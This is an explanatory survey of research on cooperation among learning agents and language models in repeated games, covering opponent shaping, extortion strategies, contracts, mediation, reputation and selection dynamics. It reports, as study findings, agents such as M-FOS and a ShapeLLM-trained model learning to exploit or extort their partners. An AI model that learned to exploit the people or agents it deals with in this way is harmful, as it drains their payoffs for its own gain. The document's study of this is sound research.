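A simplified prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 shows the update at work. Agent 1 cooperates with probability a after its partner has cooperated and with probability b after its partner has defected. Agent 2 cooperates with probability q in every round. Since cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2, the average payoffs per round are

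V₁ = 1 − [qa + (1 − q)b] + 2q

V₂ = 1 − q + 2[qa + (1 − q)b]

The expression in square brackets is how often agent 1 cooperates. Agent 2's payoff changes with q at a rate of 2(a − b) − 1. Agent 2 therefore learns to cooperate more only if agent 1 responds strongly enough to what agent 2 does, which means a must exceed b by more than 1/2.

Suppose all three probabilities start at 0.5, and η is also 0.5. The two terms then push agent 1's probabilities as follows:

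| Agent 1's probability of cooperating | Independent learner's term | Shaping term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the partner cooperates (a) | −0.5 | +2 | +1.5 |
| After the partner defects (b) | −0.5 | −2 | −2.5 |

An independent learner lowers both probabilities and moves towards always defecting. A LOLA agent raises a and lowers b, which moves it towards tit-for-tat. Its objective does not include the partner's payoff, V₂, which it uses only to predict what the partner will learn.

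In the experiments by Foerster and colleagues, each agent had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The discount factor was 0.96. The payoffs were 0, -1, -2 and -3, so the results here have 3 points added to put them on a scale of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents earned 1.94 points per player per round, an efficiency of 0.94. Pairs of independent learners earned 1.02, an efficiency of 0.02.

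Foerster and colleagues report that LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81.0%, compared with 20.8% for independent learners. The 20.8% cannot mean that a fifth of the independent pairs were cooperating, because that would have raised their average score to about 1.2 points. When agents had to estimate the derivatives from samples of play, the LOLA agents' probability of playing tit-for-tat fell to 66.4% and their average score fell to 1.83 points.

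A selfish owner would also choose LOLA over independent learning, whichever method the partner used. In a separate test, two independent learners earned 1.01 points each. When one of them switched to LOLA, it earned 1.72 and its partner 1.46. When both switched, they earned 1.96 each. Each switch also raised the pair's total. In Li and Shirado's mixed groups, by contrast, replacing GPT-4o with o1 helped the player who switched but made the group poorer.

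### When both agents use LOLA

A LOLA agent must know its partner's parameters, payoffs and learning rule to predict the partner's next learning update. The method also accounts for only one update, and its second derivatives are hard to estimate reliably. Foerster and colleagues removed the need to know the partner's parameters by having agents estimate them from the partner's past actions, though this made learning less stable.

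A more basic problem is that LOLA predicts its partner's step as if the partner were an independent learner, even when the partner is another LOLA agent. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent assumes that it can steer the other without being steered in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) also attributes LOLA's failures to this assumption, which leads agents to push ahead expecting their partner to give way. Its more stable method keeps the term that Foerster and colleagues dropped.

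The harm from this error is clearest in chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which both get 0 if they swerve. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 point and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, each loses 100. A LOLA agent playing an independent learner learned to go straight, which forced the other to swerve and earned the LOLA agent 0.94 points a round. But when two LOLA agents played, each wrongly treated the other as an independent learner. They averaged −85.96 points each, which implies that they crashed in about 86% of rounds. Two independent learners averaged roughly zero.

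### Treating the partner's learning as a game

Lu and colleagues addressed these problems with M-FOS, short for model-free opponent shaping. It places a second game on top of the first:

1. Two agents play an episode of the ordinary repeated game with fixed policies.
2. The partner updates its policy with whatever learning rule it uses.
3. M-FOS observes both policies, or in larger games a record of recent play, and chooses its own policy for the next episode.
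4. After many episodes, M-FOS adjusts how it makes these choices to increase its total payoff over all of them.

M-FOS can therefore treat the partner's learning as part of its environment and explore it by trial and error. It needs no derivatives of the partner's learning rule and can plan beyond the next update. In the prisoner's dilemma, each run of the upper game covered 100 updates. The table gives average payoffs, again with 3 points added.

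| Pair (first / second) | First agent | Second agent | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent / independent | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| LOLA / independent | 1.70 | 1.48 | 0.59 |
| LOLA / LOLA | 1.91 | 1.91 | 0.91 |
| M-FOS / independent | 2.49 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| M-FOS / LOLA | 2.27 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| M-FOS / M-FOS | 1.99 | 1.99 | 0.99 |

Against every kind of partner except itself, M-FOS earned more than it would have from mutual cooperation. The result against LOLA is less solid than the table suggests, because Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimisation methods and reported the better score for each pairing. A genetic algorithm found the strategy that exploited LOLA. With PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, M-FOS and LOLA earned 1.97 and 1.98, so they cooperated almost fully.

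### When shaping turns into extortion

A shaper can teach its partner to cooperate without always cooperating in return. In the simplified game above, the partner learns to cooperate as long as a exceeds b by more than 1/2. Suppose agent 1 cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. A partner that always cooperates earns 1.2 points a round, compared with 1 point for always defecting, while agent 1 earns 2.4. Cooperating is the partner's best response to this strategy, but most of the gain goes to agent 1.

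William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can use a fixed strategy, called extortion, to tie the two players' payoffs together so that the extortioner gets the larger share of any gain. M-FOS learned a close approximation of such a strategy when it trained against a partner that always switched to its best reply, and earned 2.29 points a round.

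Lu and colleagues found that, against an independent learner, M-FOS played tit-for-tat until its partner had learned to cooperate, then alternated between extortion and plain defection. Because the partner adapted only gradually, M-FOS could exploit it in the meantime. The partner ended with 0.86 points, less than it could have secured by always defecting.

Even so, the pair had an efficiency of 0.68, much higher than that of two independent learners, although one member of the pair became worse off.

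Shaping tends to lead to extortion when the partner adapts but cannot shape in return. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) reports that training M-FOS against independent learners commonly produces exploitation, while training two M-FOS agents to shape each other produces reciprocity. Lu and colleagues obtained reciprocity by first pairing M-FOS with independent learners, then gradually replacing those learners with other M-FOS agents. Without this schedule, the outcome of learning in the upper game would depend heavily on where the agents start, a common problem in independent learning.

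### From varied partners to cooperation

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) developed a shaping method that doesn't require higher derivatives in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. They used the prisoner's dilemma to explain why agents trained this way cooperate. An agent that meets independent learners learns to extort them rather than always defect. When two extorting agents meet, each makes it profitable for the other to cooperate more. Training therefore needs both independent learners and other learning-aware agents.

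Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that this process can occur without explicit shaping. Their agents were small recurrent neural networks that remembered the whole game so far. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a simple opponent that never learned and cooperated according to five randomly drawn probabilities. Each game lasted 100 rounds, and the agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced.

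The researchers tried A2C, a standard form of independent learning, and predictive policy improvement, which trains a network to predict actions, observations and rewards. Predictive policy improvement then simulates the next 15 rounds and makes actions with better predicted results more likely. Both algorithms led to cooperation between learning agents, in results averaged over ten random starts.

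Weis and colleagues then removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered. Agents trained only against other learners ended in mutual defection. So did agents trained in the mixed pool but told at the start whom they faced, including a simple opponent's exact probabilities. Cooperation depended on the ability to work out an opponent's behaviour during play, and agents that already knew their opponent had no need to do this.

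They also built up the process in separate stages:

1. An agent trained only against the simple opponents learned to identify each one's behaviour and switch to the best reply within a single game. Its parameters did not change during the game, so the adaptation came entirely from its memory of earlier rounds.
2. The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it. An agent that moves towards whatever pays best will cooperate if its opponent makes cooperation pay slightly more than defection.
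3. Two agents that had learned to extort then played each other. Each drew the other towards cooperation during a game, and later learning updates reinforced the change.

In the full experiment, all this happened together. The agents adapted quickly within games, which left them open to extortion, and learned more slowly between games how to extort others. Their pressure on each other led them to cooperate. Both algorithms used only an agent's own rewards, so even independent learners can come to cooperate if they train with the right partners.

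The extortion in the second stage was sometimes mild. With payoffs converted to 3, 2, 1 and 0, the agent using predictive policy improvement earned about 1.9 points a round from its frozen victim, slightly less than it would have earned from steady mutual cooperation. The A2C agent earned about 2.25. In the third stage, some pairs of A2C extortioners moved towards cooperation and then fell back into defection, depending on the random start.

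The agents cooperated selectively. Partway through training in the mixed pool, they defected heavily against simple opponents that did not behave like tit-for-tat. Weis and colleagues used a fixed 100-round game to approximate an endless one, which they consider adequate for networks of this size. A more capable agent that could count to the last round might learn to defect near the end, as in Neyman's analysis of players with limited memory.

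### Shaping language models

Weis and colleagues suggest that large language models could follow the same route, because they also adapt to what they read and train on varied material, but they did not test any. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, in several two-player games. Their method, ShapeLLM, gives the shaper a running count of past outcomes in its prompt. The partner learned after each 20-round episode, while the shaper learned only after five episodes, when it had seen the effects of several partner updates.

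Garcia Segura and colleagues used payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 for the prisoner's dilemma. Two independently trained models always ended in mutual defection and earned 1 point each. When one model was a shaper, it earned 3.96 points a round and its partner earned 0.10, averaged over five runs. The shaper cooperated at first, kept its partner cooperating for a while, and then reduced its own cooperation almost to zero. An ordinary learner given a longer record of play within an episode did no better than before, so the extra information alone didn't explain the exploitation. The team measured these payoffs after training, when the partner could no longer learn to protect itself.

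Shaping had a very different effect in a stag hunt where players earned 4 points each for hunting stag together and 1 each if both hunted hare. Nine of ten pairs of independent learners settled on hare, and the average across all ten pairs was 1.30 points per player. With a shaper, every pair settled on stag and earned about 3.96 each. The shaper had no reason to exploit its partner, because hunting stag together was already its best outcome. Shaping can therefore solve a coordination problem, which is easier than sustaining cooperation when defection is tempting.

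To obtain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. Both models then cooperated, but the shaper no longer faced a social dilemma, because it earned 6 points for cooperating with a cooperator and only 4 for defecting against one. Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered paying the shaper the sum of both players' payoffs. Under that scheme, cooperating is the shaper's best choice even against a defector, so in equilibrium the shaper cooperates while its partner defects.

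### What ordinary reinforcement learning does to cooperative models

Language models often tend to cooperate at first. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether this tendency survives when each model learns from its own payoffs. They trained several open models in three two-player games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma with its name removed and its actions labelled A and B. In all three games, average payoffs fell to the level expected from greedy play.

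This happened even though no model's training objective included harming the other. Training on individual payoffs can also destroy cooperation in language models that don't reason in text. The models in ShapeLLM's experiments answered with a single token, without a chain of thought, and still learned to defect.

Leaving a model cooperative isn't a complete solution either. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low thinking effort, cooperated so readily that agents trained to be greedy could exploit it.

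Piche and colleagues instead adapted a shaping method called Advantage Alignment. LOLA's computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for large models. Advantage Alignment needs only each player's advantages, meaning how much better an action turned out than expected. It replaces agent 1's current advantage, A₁, with

A₁ + βγ × A₂ × (discounted sum of agent 1's earlier advantages)

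A₂ is the other agent's advantage, γ the discount factor and β the strength of the shaping. Suppose βγ is 1 and an action gives agent 1 one point less than expected and agent 2 two points more. If agent 1's earlier advantages add up to +1, the action scores −1 + 2 = 1, so learning reinforces it. If they add up to −1, it scores −1 − 2 = −3, so learning discourages it. An agent therefore learns to help its partner when it has been doing better than expected and to withhold help when it has been doing worse.

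The trained models reached higher collective payoffs across the three games and resisted exploitation by greedy agents. When the researchers froze such a model and trained an independent learner against it, the learner failed to exploit it and moved towards cooperation. However, training requires both agents' advantages, which a developer running both models can provide but rival companies might not share. Once trained, each model acts only on its own observations.

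### Reciprocal Q-augmentation

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, presented a method that does not need the partner's rewards even during training. The agent learns to predict how its partner will respond to each action. It also estimates the partner's prospects by swapping roles in its own value function:

cooperative value = Q(s, own action, partner's action) + α × Q(s, predicted reply, own action)

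As in Q-learning, Q estimates future reward. The second term is the reward the agent would expect in its partner's place. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, α set to 1 and only one round to consider, if the partner cooperates, cooperating scores 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting scores 4 + 0 = 4. If the partner defects, cooperating scores 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting scores 1 + 1 = 2. The agent therefore cooperates whatever its partner does. Against a partner trained with PPO, this purely cooperative version averaged 0.7 points a round, while its partner averaged 3.7.

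The full method also trains a second policy to defect by subtracting the role-swapped term instead of adding it. The agent starts by cooperating and keeps a running total of how much lower its payoff from the partner's moves is than it would have been with a cooperative partner. If the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for a set number of rounds and then tries cooperation again.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two PPO agents earned a combined 2 points a round. A PPO agent and a switching agent earned a combined 5.99 out of a possible 6, whether Morri and colleagues trained the switching agent beforehand or let both agents learn together. In a stag hunt, the combined score rose from 4 to about 8.

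Results were weaker in the traveler's dilemma, where each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, each player receives that many points. Otherwise, both receive the lower number, but the player who named it gains 2 extra points and the other loses 2. The players' combined score, out of a possible 20, rose from 14 to 19.3 with a pretrained switching agent but only to 16.8 when both agents learned together.

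In its cooperative mode, the agent gives weight to its partner's estimated payoff, like the agents with modified rewards in the previous section. A selfish owner still benefits from the strategy, since a total of 5.99 means that each player earned almost 3 points, compared with 1 point from mutual defection. The designers wrote the switching rule that makes the agent reciprocate, whereas LOLA agents learn tit-for-tat.

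### Games with movement, talk and shared resources

Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA in the Coin Game, where a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid and collect red and blue coins. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Taking a coin of one's own colour therefore raises the pair's total by 1 point, while taking one of the other agent's colour lowers it by 1.

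Independent learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time, or a gain of 0.6 points per coin. When they had to infer the partner's parameters from its behaviour, the share fell to about 60%, or a gain of 0.2 points. Much of LOLA's benefit therefore depended on access to the partner's parameters, which a real competitor would probably keep private.

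M-FOS did not have this information in the Coin Game, a larger game in which its methods made both cooperation and exploitation possible. Two M-FOS agents earned 20.56 points each, while two PPO agents earned 4.25 each. When Lu and colleagues paired M-FOS with PPO, M-FOS earned 44.26 points and PPO lost 24.62.

Two of the games that Piche and colleagues used involve dividing items. Suppose ten hats are worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. If both claim every hat, each gets five hats, for a total of 55 points. If the second player claims none, the total is 100. That player gives up only 5 points, but has a reason to do so only if the first player returns the favour when the values are reversed. In a version called Trust-and-Split, each player's values are private, so the players must also exchange honest messages to find the best division. These games are closer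 to ordinary negotiation than a choice between two labelled actions is, although they still have fixed rules and only two participants.

CleanUp-Lite shows a limit of retaliation. Two agents can pick apples for a reward or clean a river for none, but apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent can also zap the other, removing the other from the game for five rounds. Morri and colleagues measured a total payoff of 14 when two PPO agents played each other, 16 when a PPO agent played a switching agent, and 18 when it played the purely cooperative version. These differences are small compared with the variation over five runs, so the ranking is uncertain. But the switching agent attempted far more zaps, and a zapped agent cannot clean the river. Unconditional cooperation failed badly in the prisoner's dilemma, but it may do better where the agents mainly need to divide up the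 work.

In all these experiments, two agents play at a time. Morri and colleagues limited their method to two players because an agent then knows who defected and can punish that player. In a public goods game without sanctions, an agent that stops contributing in response to one free-rider also lowers the payoffs of everyone who contributed, and may teach them to stop too.

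## The view that the rules of interaction decide the outcome

Opponent shaping and modified rewards produce cooperation only if the people who build or run an agent choose to use them, and a company that wants its agent to win negotiations may not. Tewolde and colleagues propose leaving the agents selfish and changing the game so that cooperating earns each agent more. On this view, a language model that free-rides in a one-off game has responded correctly to rules that reward free-riding, and the same ability to respond to incentives should lead it to cooperate under rules that reward cooperation.

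Many rule changes leave defection as the dominant action in the prisoner's dilemma, including letting the players talk first, letting one of them commit to a move in advance, and having an outsider recommend moves. Tewolde and colleagues study repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts, four changes that can produce cooperation in theory.

### Reputation and mediation

Under reputation, players meet a new partner at random in each round and see a record of that partner's past. A player who defects can then lose the cooperation of later partners. But players who punish defectors can be hard to tell apart from the defectors themselves. If Cara defects against Dan because he exploited somebody else, a partner who sees only Cara's own past rounds can't tell her from any other defector. Tewolde and colleagues therefore test a basic version, which shows only a partner's own rounds, and an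 extended version, which also shows the history of the people that partner played and so would show that Dan had exploited someone before Cara defected against him.

Under mediation, a third party offers to move for anyone who delegates to it and announces in advance what it will do. A useful mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player who delegates alone. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the row player then earns:

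| Row player's choice | Column delegates | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than the other two choices, and it is better than both if the other player also delegates. If the mediator cooperated on behalf of a player who delegated alone, a defector could exploit that player.

### A contract for the prisoner's dilemma

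A contract is an agreement among the players to transfer points to one another depending on their moves. The transfers add up to zero, and the contract takes effect only if every player signs.

Suppose the contract entitles each player who cooperates to t points from the other player. Two cooperators pay each other the same amount and still end with 2 points each. A lone cooperator ends with t, and the defector with 3 − t. Two defectors pay nothing and get 1 each. Cooperating is better against a cooperator if 2 > 3 − t, and better against a defector if t > 1. Both conditions reduce to t > 1, so the payment must be larger than the 1 point that a player gives up by cooperating. With a payment of 2 points, the game becomes:

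| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Row defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

A player now earns 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Cooperation is therefore the dominant action even in a single round, without any threat of future punishment. Signing is also worthwhile if the other player signs, since refusing would return them to the original game, where each earns 1 point.

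The requirement that everyone sign is important. In 2005, Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed that players who can each promise payments unilaterally still won't cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues cover all four changes in their Theorem 1. If some combination of actions in a one-off game would give every player more than one of the game's Nash equilibria does, the players can reach those better payoffs in equilibrium under mediation or contracts. They can also do so under repetition or the extended version of reputation if the continuation probability is high enough. The equilibrium is subgame perfect, so any threats in it are credible.

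The proof extends the grim-trigger argument behind the folk theorem. Players punish any departure from the prescribed strategies by switching to the original equilibrium. For mediation and contracts, choosing a different proposal also counts as a departure.

Theorem 1 implies that all four changes can support full cooperation among perfectly rational players, so large differences between the changes in an experiment must come from how the actual players use them. Like the folk theorem, though, it does not rule out bad equilibria, such as everyone rejecting the contract and defecting.

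### Six models in four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning). They told every model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times. In the repetition and reputation conditions, each round had a 0.8 probability of being followed by another, and the models saw the last three rounds. In the mediation and contract conditions, each model proposed a design, all the models voted, and the winning design took effect.

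The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a traveler's dilemma with numbers from 2 to 5, and a trust game. In the trust game, an investor and a partner get 10 points each if both cooperate. A partner who keeps all the returns gets 20 and leaves the investor with nothing. An investor who holds back gets 6 if the partner shares and 4 otherwise. Only the partner gains by defecting whatever the other player does, but an investor who foresees this will hold back.

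The table converts the average payoffs into efficiencies. The last column gives the average after a process of selection between models.

| Rule change | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, basic | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
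| Reputation, extended | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The figures in the first row are low because the recent models almost always defected, with or without reasoning. With contracts, the same six models achieved 80% of the possible gain, even though they were still told to maximise their own points. Only the rules changed, so this is strong evidence that rules matter.

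Contracts are less dominant than the averages suggest. In the prisoner's dilemma, repetition did nearly as well, and in the trust game it did best. Contracts and mediation gained their lead in the other two games, where GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round even under repetition. In the three-player game, a contract also has the advantage of penalizing only the defector.

Some models handled the new rules badly. GPT-4o reached an efficiency of only 0.24 under mediation. Tewolde and colleagues report that it sometimes recognised that delegating was dominant but still chose at random, in order to "stay unpredictable". In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the other players did, but in the trust game, proposals from every model except Claude succeeded only 50% to 67% of the time.

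Contracts also shifted points between models. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had cooperated. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Claude's average varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts.

When GPT-5.2 classified the models' written reasoning, the most common reasons for their decisions were maximising their own payoff and playing an equilibrium. GPT-5.2 also played the games, so this evidence has the same weaknesses as the classified justifications in the sanctions experiment. Still, the evidence fits the claim that the models cooperated out of self-interest.

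### Selection among models

People may switch to whichever model earns the most, so a model that does well in a mixed group could later disappear. Tewolde and colleagues simulate this with replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which strategies with higher payoffs spread. Each of the six models starts with an equal share of a large population. At every step, the simulation calculates each model's average payoff against the current population and updates its share:

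new share ∝ old share × e^(0.1 × average payoff)

It then rescales the shares so they add up to 1. After 1,000 steps, the models that earned more have largely replaced the others, although no model learns or changes.

Suppose half the population always cooperates in a one-off prisoner's dilemma and the other half always defects. Cooperators average 1 point and defectors 2, so the cooperators' share falls from 50% to 47.5% in one step and keeps falling. Average earnings drop from 1.5 points towards 1.

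If the game repeats with a continuation probability of 0.8 and grim-trigger players replace the unconditional cooperators, a grim-trigger player averages 2 points per round against another grim-trigger player and 0.8 against a defector. A defector averages 1.4 against a grim-trigger player and 1 against another defector. In an even mixture, grim trigger earns 1.4 and defection 1.2, so selection favours grim trigger, and its lead grows as it becomes more common.

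In the experiments, the effect of selection also depended on the rules. Without any rule change, selection lowered average efficiency from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition, it raised efficiency from 0.59 to 0.99, and with mediation or contracts it led to almost full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues could not simulate selection under reputation, because a model's payoff there depends on the whole changing group rather than on a fixed match-up.

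However, the outcome also depends on the starting population. In the repeated example, grim trigger spreads only if its share is above 25%. This threshold equals the required belief calculated earlier, because the probability that a randomly matched player meets grim trigger is its share of the population. Tewolde and colleagues began with equal shares of six models, most of which could cooperate conditionally. A population with very few such models could move toward defection under the same rules.

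### When partners change

In the prisoner's dilemma, efficiency fell from 0.77 with the same partner to 0.41 or 0.36 with changing partners, even though the records of past play should have made cooperation worthwhile. Under reputation, the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no history, and they defected at least 80% of the time against partners who had just defected. The extended records, which the theorem requires, produced less cooperation than the basic ones, perhaps because the models handled the longer histories poorly.

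People also cooperate less when their partners change. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared five small open models with data from a 2022 experiment in which people played 100 rounds. Participants cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with shuffled partners. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both versions. Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Falcon's stayed above 87%. Llama and Phi cooperated more when partners changed, with Phi's rate rising from 28% to 50%.

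The shuffled version gave the models no record of a new partner's behaviour, so a selfish player had little reason to cooperate. The people adjusted in the direction theory predicts, but most of the models did not. The models Tewolde and colleagues tested made the opposite mistake, cooperating too little when records gave them a reason to.

Gao and Raffo's comparison is weak evidence about more capable models because the models they tested had roughly seven or eight billion parameters. They also told each model in the prompt that it was a human with limited ability to compute optimal strategies, and the model's partner in the shuffled version had no memory. They ran no statistical tests.

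### How models respond to the expected length of a game

Tewolde and colleagues also varied the continuation probability in the prisoner's dilemma. Under repetition, the average payoff barely changed, from 1.86 points at 0.7 to 1.77 at 0.8 and 1.84 at 0.9. All three probabilities are above the threshold for cooperation, but the belief a player needs to prefer grim trigger falls from 43% at 0.7 to 11% at 0.9, so players who followed this logic would have had more reason to cooperate as the probability rose. Under basic reputation, payoffs fell instead, from 1.54 at 0.7 to 1.32 at 0.9.

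Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, tested a wider range of continuation probabilities, from 0.5 to 0.99, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. This let them work out its strategy, not just how often it cooperated.

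The change did not affect how Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama-3.3-70B played. Gemini 2.5 Pro became less likely to cooperate at the start and after mutual cooperation, while GPT-5 became less likely to do so after mutual defection. GPT-4o's responses shifted in no consistent direction.

Ignoring the horizon was costly for Claude's strategy but not for Llama's. Llama always used grim trigger, which remains an equilibrium throughout this range. Claude defected after a partner exploited it but returned to cooperation after mutual defection. A partner who always defects against this strategy gets 5 points, then 1, then 5 again. With continuation probability δ, its average per round is

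(5 + δ) / (1 + δ)

Steady cooperation would give the partner an average of 3 points. Defecting gives it more for any δ below 1, and the same only if the game never ends. At δ = 0.5, the defector averages 3.67 points and Claude 0.33. A model can therefore cooperate perfectly with copies of itself and still be easy to exploit. Gemini and GPT-5 did adjust to the horizon, but their strategies were not equilibria in any of these versions either.

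In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) put language models into tournaments with classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. Matches had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, depending on the tournament, and players with higher average scores grew in number after every phase. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger can sustain cooperation at 10% and 25% but not at 75%. Google's Gemini models adapted well to changing conditions and exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative, which was disastrous in hostile tournaments. The models were small and are now old, and each tournament ran only once.

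The models often mentioned the expected length of the game when they explained their moves, but they did not always use it well. In one match with a 25% chance of ending after each round, Gemini defected because the game might end soon and its opponent had defected in two of the first three rounds. The opponent was playing a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, which defects only after the other player has defected, so it was retaliating for Gemini's own defections. Even if the opponent was about to defect once more, Gemini would have earned about 9 more points on average by cooperating for the rest of the game, compared with about 5 by continuing to defect.

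A known last round is an easier test, because defecting there gives a higher payoff whatever a player believes about its partner. Pal and colleagues told their five models that a game would last exactly ten rounds. GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the last, while the other four models cooperated to the end. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found a similar split among 25 models. Anthropic's frontier models cooperated 57% of the time in the final round, while Google's newest models cooperated until punishment was no longer possible and then always defected.

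A model that fails to defect at the end can still play well overall. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) found that models did particularly well in the family of repeated games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* found that language models matched and sometimes beat the best of 240 classic strategies in a tournament. Models can do well without being forgiving. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 defected permanently after a single defection by the other player.

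These differences are a problem for a strong version of the view, in which the rules alone decide the outcome. Across Affonso's games, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the best predictor of a model's rate was the company that made it. The wording of the instructions can also change the result. When Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points" to their prompt, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to almost always defecting, even though the game was still repeated. But Tewolde and colleagues gave their models a similar instruction, and those models mostly cooperated under repetition.

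### Contributions that ignore the risk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studied models in a collective-risk dilemma, where a group has to pay to avoid a disaster. Six players each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group raises 120 units, the players keep what they have left. If it falls short, they all lose what they have left with probability p.

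If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep 40(1 − p). For players who care only about the average payoff, reaching the target is therefore worthwhile when p is above 1/2. In the original experiment on people, groups reached the target in half of the games when p was 90% and in none when it was 10%.

Four of the five models contributed roughly the equal share at every risk above zero. All except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when the risk was zero and the money protected nobody, so a strong dislike of risk might explain the first result but not the second. When asked separately, several models could identify which choice had the higher average payoff, yet their contributions hardly changed.

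Part of this behaviour came from the instructions, which never stated the player's goal. Making the wording neutral made little difference on its own at zero risk. When Huynh and colleagues added that only the player's own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution at zero risk fell from 18 units to 0.3, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 19.9 to 1.4. With this addition, only GPT-5.6 Luna responded strongly to the size of the risk, contributing 7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%.

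The models responded more to their partners than to the risk, but not in the most profitable way. Huynh and colleagues grouped each model with five programmed players that never contributed, so the group could not reach its target. Every model still contributed something, and Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept contributing even after it could be seen from the record that success was impossible.

The study also complicates the finding that selection promotes cooperation. Qwen3-235B usually paid its share for nine rounds and nothing in the last. If the other five players pay exactly their share, the group raises 118 units and misses the target. With a 90% risk of loss, the player that skipped the last payment expects to keep 2.2 units and the others 2 each, when all six could have kept 20. Skipping the payment lowers everyone's expected earnings, but the player that skips still expects to earn more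 than the rest of its group.

In a simulated population of six agents, all playing in the same group, selection favoured Qwen. At a risk of 90%, groups of the selected models reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for a model chosen at random. With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, agents could also copy members of successful groups, so selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini, which reliably contributed its share. Tewolde and colleagues used replicator dynamics, which assumes a very large population, so their results may not apply to a market with only a few agents.

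### Enforcement and trust

In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, the software always carried out the contract's payments and the mediator's announced plan. Agents that belong to different companies and meet online may share no court or payment system. Tewolde and colleagues accept that transfers are often impossible, for example when an item is worth much more to its owner than to anyone else.

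A contract may work even if enforcement is imperfect. If a defector's payment of t points goes through with probability e, a player who cares about the average payoff should cooperate when e × t is above 1. With a payment of 2 points, enforcement must succeed more than half the time. If it succeeds only a quarter of the time, the payment must be more than 4 points. Larger payments can make up for weak enforcement, but only if the defector has enough points to cover them and cannot avoid them by opening a new account. Players who use a mediator need some way to check that it follows its plan, because its operator could secretly defect for one client while cooperating for the other, which would give the first 3 points and the second nothing.

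Players can enforce the rules themselves without an outside authority, but they may choose not to. Copies of o1-mini, for example, mostly avoided the institution with sanctions.

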